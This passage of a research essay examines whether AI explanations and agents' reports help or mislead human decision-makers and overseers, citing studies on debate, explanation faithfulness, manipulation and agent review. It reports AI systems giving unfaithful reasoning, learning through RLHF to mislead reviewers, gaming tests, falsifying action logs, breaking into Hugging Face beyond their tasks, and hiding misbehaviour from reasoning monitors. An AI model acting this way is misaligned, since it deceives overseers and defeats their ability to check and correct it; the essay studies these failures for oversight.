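The comparison with consultancy has a different limit, because an adviser who is wrong half the time is a fair stand-in for a model that may be trying to mislead, but not for an ordinary one. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, judges who accepted everything would score 90%, more than the 84% that Michael's judges achieved with debates. Kenton and colleagues made the test more realistic in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) by letting the models choose which answer to defend. The wrong answer still convinced judges less often in debates than in consultancies, but these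 judges were language models. They did clearly better with debate than without help when debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed on tasks without a hidden text.

Human judges also have their own opinions, which don't come into play when the questions are about an unfamiliar story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on factual claims about Covid-19, a subject on which people disagree strongly. Human judges assessed the claims after either a debate between two AI advisers or a consultation with one. Debate made them about 10 percentage points more accurate overall. The benefit was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics. Debate therefore helped least when people's existing beliefs were most likely to lead them to the wrong answer, although it didn't make them less accurate.

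### What each remedy costs

The next table shows how each remedy changed acceptance of advice that already came with an explanation. The rows for links and for arguments on both sides come from the experiments by Kim and by Palod. All changes in d' are approximate.

| Remedy | Right advice accepted (points) | Wrong advice accepted (points) | Change in d' | Extra time | What people could check against |
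|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide first, wait or ask (Buçinca and colleagues) | −5 | −16 | +0.3 | 30 seconds, a first answer or a click | The photograph |
| Disclaimer (Bo and colleagues, LSAT) | +5 | −12 | +0.4 | Almost none | The question |
| Uncertain words marked (Bo and colleagues, LSAT) | −14 | −18 | +0.1 | Some | The question |
| Final answer left out (Bo and colleagues, LSAT) | −8 | −19 | +0.3 | More than the other two changes | The question |
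| Links to sources (Kim and colleagues) | +2 | −6 | +0.3 | Depends on whether people click | The linked pages |
| Arguments for both sides instead of one (Palod and colleagues) | −6 | −11 | +0.1 | More to read | Little that they could use |

Debate doesn't fit into the table because its judges hear a case for each answer and get no single recommendation to accept or reject.

Every remedy reduced acceptance of wrong advice, and most also reduced acceptance of right advice. The estimates come from different tasks and mostly small samples, so the order of the rows by d' means little. The clearest successes gave people a way to check the answer, without which a pause is of little use. Buçinca's participants could look at the plate, Michael's and Khan's judges could read quotations from the story, and people in the maze experiments could see the route cross a wall. Palod's participants had hard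 physics problems and two arguments they couldn't evaluate, and they mostly became more cautious.

Whether caution improves accuracy overall also depends on how often the AI is right. Buçinca's forcing functions raised accuracy by about one point with an AI that was right on 75% of the meals. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right on 90% of them, their accuracy would fall by about 2.6 points, because they would lose about 4.5 points on the right recommendations and gain 1.9 on the wrong ones.

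Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. That would save time and preserve most of the benefit of good advice. But the system would have to identify those cases, and the obvious signal, the AI's own confidence, would miss confident mistakes like those in Bansal's experiment.

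## Is an explanation a disclosure or a means of influence?

One reason to explain AI advice, besides improving decisions, is that people who act on a recommendation or are affected by the result may want to know what it is based on. An explanation that tells them is a disclosure, meaning that it gives them what they need to judge the advice for themselves.

People usually object to a disclosure because it omits something, such as a side effect left off a medicine leaflet. Explanations of AI advice are a harder case because they can be entirely true and hide nothing. Yet in several experiments, people who read them accepted more recommendations without clearly getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

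Sometimes people trust AI advice too little, and an explanation that makes them accept more of it corrects that mistake. A developer might defend such explanations on this ground, but one who wants people to know how reliable a system is can tell them how often it is right. That figure would make people more cautious about a poor system, whereas a fluent argument for each answer may make them more willing to accept what it says.

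### One sentence, three situations

Suppose that an AI system advises a loan officer to turn down an application, and gives as its reason that the applicant's debts take up 60% of her income. The figure is correct. What the officer has learned from it depends on facts that she can't see on the screen:

- The system relied on the debts, and the applicant really could not afford the repayments. The explanation is faithful and the advice is sound.
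- The system relied on the debts, but most of them are a car loan that ends next month, so she could easily afford the repayments. The explanation is faithful and the advice is wrong.
- The system relied on her postcode. It would have advised against her with half the debts, and in her favour with the same debts and a different address. The explanation is plausible but does not state what produced the answer.

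Only the postcode version clearly fails as a disclosure. With the car loan, the officer knows which figure to check, and she would find the mistake in the loan agreement. If she accepts the recommendation because heavy debts sound like a good reason to refuse, she has made the wrong decision even though the explanation disclosed what it should.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters if the reader can verify the answer. That applies here up to a point. The officer could work out whether the debts justify a refusal, whatever the system relied on. But she would not find out that the system treats some neighbourhoods worse than others. The applicant might pay off the car loan, apply again and get the same refusal.

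### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The officer reads the same sentence in all three situations, so reading it more carefully won't help her tell them apart. Someone has to change the input and see whether the recommendation changes.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four conditions for a faithful explanation. The stated reasons must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on them rather than on something else, and the explanation must include every factor critical to the answer. The reasoning should also be sound by the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law. Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but also write that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly. The looser version makes more sense, because if faithful explanations had to be sound,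 none could accurately report a bad argument, and readers most need to see bad arguments.

In most tests of faithfulness, the experimenter adds something that ought not to matter, such as a hint, to a question. The experimenter then picks out the cases where the model seems to have followed the hint and checks whether the explanation mentions it.

### How often explanations leave out the cause

An early result came from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). In one test, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the correct option in the prompts was always in the same position, such as answer B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their written reasoning contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

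Reasoning models write a trace before they answer, but the trace often omits what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting six kinds of hint in exam questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found that traces that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it. Readers in Steyvers's experiment were more confident in answers with longer explanations, so traces that omit the hint may also inspire more confidence.

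Barez and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers could trace a model's internal computation. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that passed through the value 0.8 and ended at 4. Internally, it had started from the hinted answer and worked backward to 0.8 as a step that would lead to 4.

Young ran Chen's test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions. When a hint had changed the answer, the share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

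Users who see only the final answer learn less than these figures suggest. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched for words connected with the hint in about 10,500 responses where a model had chosen the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Such words appeared in the trace but not in the answer in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the best score in the other study, but 92.5% of its responses here mentioned the hint only in the trace.

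The real gap between traces and answers may well be smaller. The search words included "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in a long trace for unrelated reasons. A model may also have chosen the suggested option without using the hint, in which case its answer left nothing out.

Planted hints are also a narrow test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes in real conversations. Their method picks out an unexpected response, proposes a cause, edits the prompt to remove that cause and generates 30 new responses. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30, so the names had evidently caused the error. The method also found unfaithful traces from reasoning models without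 a planted hint.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. An AI agent using any of them was no better at predicting which edits would change the response than an agent that saw only the conversation. For now, making an edit and checking the response is more informative than inspecting the model with these tools.

### What explanations still reveal

An explanation can leave things out and still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age, a faithful explanation should mention age.

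They collected answers and explanations from 18 models on tasks such as diagnosis, income prediction and moral dilemmas. Five other models acted as observers and predicted the answers to 7,000 closely related questions, with and without the explanations. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

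Explanations helped observers predict a model's answers, with gains of 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. For example, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% would be a gain of 30%, because it is nine of a possible 30 points. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information about the model itself, and are not just plausible arguments that any model could write.

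But most of the possible improvement was still missing, and about 5% to 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. But when the sexes were swapped, the model chose to swerve and kill the four men.

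Some of these failures may be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so a single run cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. Karvonen's method allows for this by repeating each question 30 times, but Mayne and colleagues collected one answer per question. The questions also described each case with a short list of features, which probably makes the relevant ones easier to name than in most real advice.

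Together, these studies show that a model's explanation usually provides some evidence about the model but quite often omits a factor that decided the answer. Many researchers still treat reasoning text as a reliable disclosure. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers about such reasoning, and in 21.7% of them a central method or safety claim depended on the reasoning being faithful. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

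### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

An explanation that misstates the cause of a recommendation is misleading, whatever anyone intended. It is less clear how to judge an open and accurate explanation that a developer displays because it makes people agree.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's power to decide. The companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. On this account, people who know about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. If they give in to it, they may have acted for a bad reason, but nobody has manipulated them. A visible explanation would therefore not be manipulative, even if it persuaded people to follow wrong advice.

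However, people can read an explanation without noticing how it affects them. The hidden-influence account defines an influence as hidden if people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so. Steyvers's readers could see that some explanations were longer, but they may not have realised that the length was making them more confident. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports experiments in which researchers altered explanations to steer people's decisions, and the participants typically noticed nothing wrong. The hidden-influence account can therefore give grounds to condemn some explanations even though people can read them.

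In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He describes a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She feels guilty and cancels the trip. She may know what he is doing, but it still seems manipulative. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, a car salesman's ploy would stop being manipulation once the customer saw through it, even though the salesman had done nothing differently. It would also be too easy to conclude that the remedy is to educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators.

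Klenk proposes that someone manipulates a person by trying to get them to do, think or feel something while disregarding whether the chosen method reveals any reasons for it. The manipulator may even know good reasons, as long as revealing them played no part in the choice of method. Klenk doesn't think this is always wrong, since parents often do it with young children. He first called it careless influence, but *Rethinking Manipulation* uses "indifference" instead, because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

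A developer who tries ten ways of explaining loan recommendations and keeps whichever leads loan officers to accept the most fits Klenk's description of manipulation. Another developer might choose the same design because it best helped officers tell good recommendations from bad ones. An officer sees the same screen either way, so she can't tell whether the developer is manipulating her unless she knows how the developer chose the design.

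This makes Klenk's account useful for judging developers but less useful for protecting users. On this account, a developer who sincerely believes that explanations inform people is not manipulating anyone, even if the explanations only make people agree. Developers of language models may not have deliberately chosen to make explanations persuasive. Palod and colleagues suspect that post-hoc explanations are so persuasive because developers train models on human approval, which rewards text that satisfies people. A developer who trains a model this way without checking whether its explanations inform anyone comes close to Klenk's description of manipulation, but may not be trying to influence any particular decision.

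### Reasons that people can contest

There is also a moral case for explanations that does not depend on average accuracy. Someone who hears the reason for a verdict can respond to that reason, not just accept or reject the verdict. The applicant with the car loan can point out that the loan ends next month. Her objection may succeed even if most loan officers ignore the explanation, and giving her the chance to make it treats her as someone capable of judging and replying.

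An explanation helps someone contest a decision only if the stated reasons are the ones that determined it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a related point about manipulation, which is that someone who is reasoning may still be deliberating on "merely apparent reasons". If the system relied on an applicant's postcode but cited her debts, she can win the argument about her debts without changing the decision.

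A faithful reason can also be a poor basis for contesting a decision if someone has selected it for its effect. Suppose the system relied on the applicant's debts and on a six-month gap in her employment, which she spent in hospital. The developer has found that officers accept refusals most readily when the explanation mentions only debts, so the interface leaves out the gap. The debts did count, and the officer can check them. But the applicant never learns that the gap counted too, and although it was the weaker reason, it was the one she could have answered. If the gap was critical to the system's answer, the explanation is incomplete by Barez's conditions, and no reader could discover that from the text.

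The defence is therefore much stronger when an explanation includes the weak points of a recommendation than when it presents only the best case. It also depends on the reader having time and a way to reply, which an officer with a queue of applications may not have.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Three articles of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, are relevant to this question. They concern systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness.

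Article 13 requires the provider to make a system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The instructions must cover matters such as the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, how to interpret its output. The article does not require an explanation next to every recommendation.

Article 14 requires human oversight. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, override its output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. But people can be aware of an influence and still be swayed by it. Klenk describes a woman who works in online marketing and understands why she sees advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She had no plans to have children, but the advertisements still make her doubt that decision.

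Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The loan applicant could use this right to find out what part the system played in the decision to refuse her loan.

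None of the three articles requires evidence that explanations improve decisions or sets a test of whether they are faithful. A regulator could argue that Article 13 implicitly requires such evidence, because an explanation that leads deployers to accept more wrong output does not help them use the output appropriately. But the article does not state this explicitly.

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

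Requiring evidence might not be enough either. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 194 students in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning. The students wrote explanations for a device that screens patients for diabetic eye disease, and had to follow a transparency policy. Some got a one-sentence policy, while others got a detailed list of requirements, which included evidence that the documentation served the policy's purpose.

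In the first experiment, the policy's length and stated purpose made little difference, and participants often ignored it. In the second, stricter enforcement increased formal compliance, but most explanations were still poorly suited to medical staff and patients. The most common fault was writing for other developers. Participants had only about eight hours for the task and no training in clinical communication, but Nahar and colleagues note that most real projects also lack a specialist in explaining AI to users.

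## What does this mean for people who judge an AI's account of its own behaviour?

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on human overseers, who are responsible for judging whether an AI system has behaved, or will behave, acceptably. Increasingly, they have to judge the work of agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps by browsing websites, editing files or running code. An agent usually delivers its result with an account of how it got there, such as a short report, a list of its actions or the reasoning it wrote along the way. The overseer reads the account and decides whether to approve the work.

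Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix how a program totals customers' charges. The agent reports that the program now handles refunds and that all the tests pass. The developer has to judge whether the program is right and whether the agent's methods were acceptable, since it could have made the tests pass by deleting one that failed. Approving a bad change because the report sounds convincing is much the same mistake as following a wrong recommendation because its explanation sounds convincing. So the two acceptance rates still apply, as the shares of acceptable and unacceptable work that overseers approve.

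### How oversight differs from taking advice

In some of the experiments on advice, participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. But an overseer who approves a flawed change may not hear about the flaw for months, or ever. So if overseers underestimate how easily a model can justify bad work, they will have little chance to discover that error.

Checking usually takes more effort too, because a long run can involve far more steps than anyone wants to read. If people weigh that effort against the chance of a mistake, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, they are likely to check least when runs are long and usually turn out fine.

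An AI's account of its own behaviour is also about the system that wrote it. Kim's participants could look up how many South Americans live in Brazil, and it didn't matter how the AI had arrived at its answer. A developer can't look up why an agent deleted a file. The agent's account is part of the evidence, and the tests with planted hints found that such accounts quite often leave out the factor that decided the answer. Fok and Weld's argument that faithfulness hardly matters therefore applies to the program the agent wrote, but not to the agent's reasons or methods.

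All this should make a convincing but wrong account more harmful than it is in a laboratory. Other differences should make it less harmful. Companies can train their overseers and give them hours instead of seconds, and more is at stake than a few cents. Overseers can run automated tests, and they can usually compare the agent's report with a log, a record of the agent's actions that software keeps separately. But most of Kim's participants never opened the links they had, and MIT Solve's experts were no less swayed by rationales than its community screeners.

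### When the writer has learned from human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters sometimes mistake a bad argument for a good one, the model can earn higher ratings by becoming more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens when nobody intends it.

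In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Reviewers could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, so few reviewers could have read one in full. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether a Python program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Reviewers didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

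Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, once on people's judgements of similar arguments and once on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' replies. After training, reviewers approved the answers and programs more often, although neither became much more accurate. The last row of the table covers only cases that the model got wrong both before and after training.

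| | Answers, trained on judgements of arguments | Answers, trained on general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Reviewers' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | +18.3 points |

Wen's reviewers became more likely to approve answers and, unlike participants in many of the experiments on explanations, worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the models' accuracy stayed the same, the published figures imply that nearly all the extra approvals of programs went to wrong programs. Reviewers approved fewer right answers than before from the model that learned from judgements of arguments. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, approval rose only slightly or fell, so what they rewarded seems to matter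 more than training itself.

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were often consistent but untruthful, or used cherry-picked or invented evidence. This kind of training could therefore remove the contradictions that had alerted Kim's and Si's participants. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

These models were small by current standards, and larger ones that learn from a wider mix of signals may behave differently. For the programs, Wen and colleagues also used passing the two simplest tests as a stand-in for human approval. They chose this stand-in because reviewers in a pilot study relied on a few simple tests, and it matched reviewers' verdicts almost as well as the reviewers matched one another.

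### Reviewing an agent's actions

Wen's reviewers judged finished answers and programs. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who reviewed what an agent, Magentic-UI, had done. Magentic-UI works in a web browser and displays its plan, each action, summaries and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

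In the first study, participants used the agent for tasks such as ordering a pizza or comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. Most often the agent had estimated a child's price it couldn't find, and only half of the people affected noticed. In one pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three added items, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

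The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text cited screenshots, and a "specification" listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong results as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. Each format was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Several participants accepted a wrong result because the process looked reasonable, and one wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical", but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly.

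For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification and linked each requirement to the relevant step. Every participant judged four results with the original display and four with the new one, and half of the results were wrong. The acceptance counts below follow from the published accuracies.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
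| Wrong results accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught errors faster with the new display, but they accepted just as many wrong results and were more confident when they did. These findings are all uncertain because there were so few judgements. The true difference in how often people accepted wrong results could be almost 30 points in either direction, the interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

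The green ticks in the display may explain the extra confidence. A tick appeared beside each requirement that the agent's own trace recorded as met, even when the trace was wrong. The ticks looked like the result of an inspection but only repeated the agent's claims.

### Looking without finding

*Looks Fine to Me* is about whether people check an AI's work in the right place. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom had realised only afterwards that they had accepted work without evaluating it. They then had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in another two. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect: it passed the checks but broke a requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

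Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 unfixed cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. The time they spent was a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect. They averaged 5.8 minutes when they left one unfixed and 10.8 when they fixed it.

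In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but often what they did couldn't have exposed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should come to zero.

In 40 cases, participants tested a specific risk that arose from the requirements, and they fixed the defect in 26 of them. In the other 31 cases, they fixed two. Skill may explain part of this correlation, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%. The defects also varied in difficulty, with the share of participants who fixed each one ranging from 8% to 75%.

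After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half, compared with 28% in the first. Practice may have contributed, but the improvement suggests that overseers fix fewer defects when nobody tells them what they missed. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people encountered those 11 defects, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

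In both this study and the one on Magentic-UI, people approved a lot of bad work when they had the agent's account of it. Neither had a group that reviewed the work without an account, so the studies don't show how much of that approval the account caused.

### What overseers do at work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) looks at ordinary work, where nobody plants a defect and asks people to find it. The researchers interviewed 17 developers who regularly use software agents, 12 of them at the company where the researchers worked. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. Afterwards, many treated its plan as a faithful description of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the output for anything odd. Some simply trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language or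 library.

One developer did read and approve every line, and others were less strict with prototypes than with serious products, which is sensible when time is limited. Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't measure how many errors got through, but the developers' shortcuts resemble the ones that failed in the other two studies. People in those studies accepted wrong results because the plan looked reasonable, and accepted defective code because it passed the checks.

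Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who delegate a task for long enough also lose the practice they need to judge it. They warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight feeds into the training of later models. Their argument draws on other people's research and includes no new experiment. Wen's results show how such a loop could arise, because a careless approval rewards whatever persuaded the overseer. Dissanayake's study found no association between experience with agents and how many defects people fixed, but its 36 participants were too few to rule out a slow loss of skill.

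### Is it worth reading the reasoning?

Overseers often have an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and that reasoning can contain evidence they couldn't get elsewhere. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group, then examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

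A list of actions would have shown the attack but revealed much less about its purpose. The purpose matters for what a developer does next, because clearer instructions might help an agent that misunderstood its limits but are less likely to help one that recognised the limits and crossed them.

The investigation also shows how hard such evidence is to use. In around 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified records of actions. The investigators found only small-scale cases but couldn't rule out others, so overseers can't assume that a log is independent of the agent it describes. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so METR had to delegate much of the analysis to what it calls "often-unreliable AI agents". This meant that the investigators also relied on AI accounts of AI behaviour.

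Reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well a model's reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and can sometimes escape detection in tests that instruct it to try. The model card, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease". According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending its design until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

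OpenAI points out that its evidence of evasion comes largely from these adversarial tests. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Better behaviour would reduce the number of flags, but so would reasoning that reveals less, if the flags depend partly on what the model writes in its reasoning. An overseer needs other evidence to tell which has happened, and OpenAI itself calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

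An admission in an agent's reasoning is therefore stronger evidence than the lack of one, because the agent may have left out what mattered. If an agent writes that an action is out of scope and then takes it, the overseer has a good reason to investigate. Reading a trace to look for trouble makes sense, but approving work because the trace looks clean is risky, especially if this replaces checking the work itself.

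### Four practices for overseers

A reviewer could read the original request, check the changed files or the log, and write down a provisional verdict before reading the agent's report. This resembles Buçinca's forcing functions, which reduced acceptance of wrong advice but also somewhat reduced acceptance of right advice. Extending that result to agents is an inference. The approach may also be hard to use on a long run, because participants in the Magentic-UI studies felt lost when they saw pieces of evidence without the process around them. A reviewer with little time could start with the actions whose errors would do the most harm, such as deletions, payments and changes to tests.

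**Reviewers can turn claims into checks** by asking, for each important claim in the report, what would look different if it were false. If the agent reports that all tests pass, the reviewer compares the list of tests before and after the run. If it reports that refunds work, the reviewer enters a charge and an equal refund. Dissanayake's study supports this practice more directly than it supports the others, but participants weren't randomly assigned to make specific checks. A report can also leave things out, and Park's participants missed most omissions. If the reviewer writes a list of requirements before the run, it helps to reveal what the report doesn't mention.

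**A second model could look for the best evidence that the work is unacceptable** and quote the log entries or lines of code that support it. Debate has helped people answer questions about stories when they could read quotations, but applying that result to an agent's conduct is another inference. The quotations matter because objections that readers couldn't check mostly made them more cautious. Asking a second agent to do the same task is a weaker test because two models can make the same mistake, although one developer in Dhanorkar's study felt more confident when two agents agreed.

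A team can test its reviewers by giving them work it already knows to be acceptable or unacceptable and counting how much of each they approve. Experimenters have long tested people this way. The idea that such tests would improve everyday oversight is an inference, though the gains after feedback in Dissanayake's study are encouraging.

### A worked measurement

Suppose that a company wants to know whether its reviewers should see an agent's own report. It collects 200 runs that experts have examined at length, of which 100 were acceptable and 100 broke a rule. Each run goes to one group of reviewers with only the log and to another group with the log and the report. The company assigns reviewers to the groups at random. These are the invented results:

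| | Log only | Log and report |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable runs approved | 78 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Unacceptable runs approved | 30 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.12 | −0.62 |

The report hardly changed how well reviewers told acceptable runs from unacceptable ones, but it made them much readier to approve. If one run in 100 breaks a rule in ordinary use, the same acceptance rates would have these effects over 10,000 runs:

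| | Log only | Log and report |
|---|---|---|
| Violations approved | 30 | 48 |
| Acceptable runs rejected | 2,178 | 990 |
| Correct decisions | 77.9% | 89.6% |

Reviewers who saw the report made a larger share of correct decisions, but they also approved 60% more violations, which a company that looked only at that share would miss. They approved 18 more violations and rejected 1,188 fewer acceptable runs, so the report is worth showing only if missing a violation is less than 66 times as bad as rejecting an acceptable run. That might be true for typing errors on a website, but it is unlikely to be true for an agent that can delete customers' records.

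The company should also check how precise its figures are. With 100 judgements in each cell, the 18-point rise in approved violations has a margin of about 13 points either way, even if every judgement is independent. With 25 per cell, the margin would be about 27 points, so the company couldn't tell whether the report did any harm. The company also needs to test many different violations, because a few easy or difficult ones could determine the result.

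Reviewers will probably be more suspicious in a test where half the runs are bad than in their normal work, where almost every run is fine. Mixing known cases into the normal queue, with the reviewers' general consent, would give a more realistic figure. The planted violations may also be unrealistic. Wen's group tried a method that had detected planted flaws almost perfectly, and it did no better than chance on the misleading outputs that had emerged from ordinary training. Reviewers who catch planted violations might likewise miss real ones, so the company should add real failures to its test set as it finds them.
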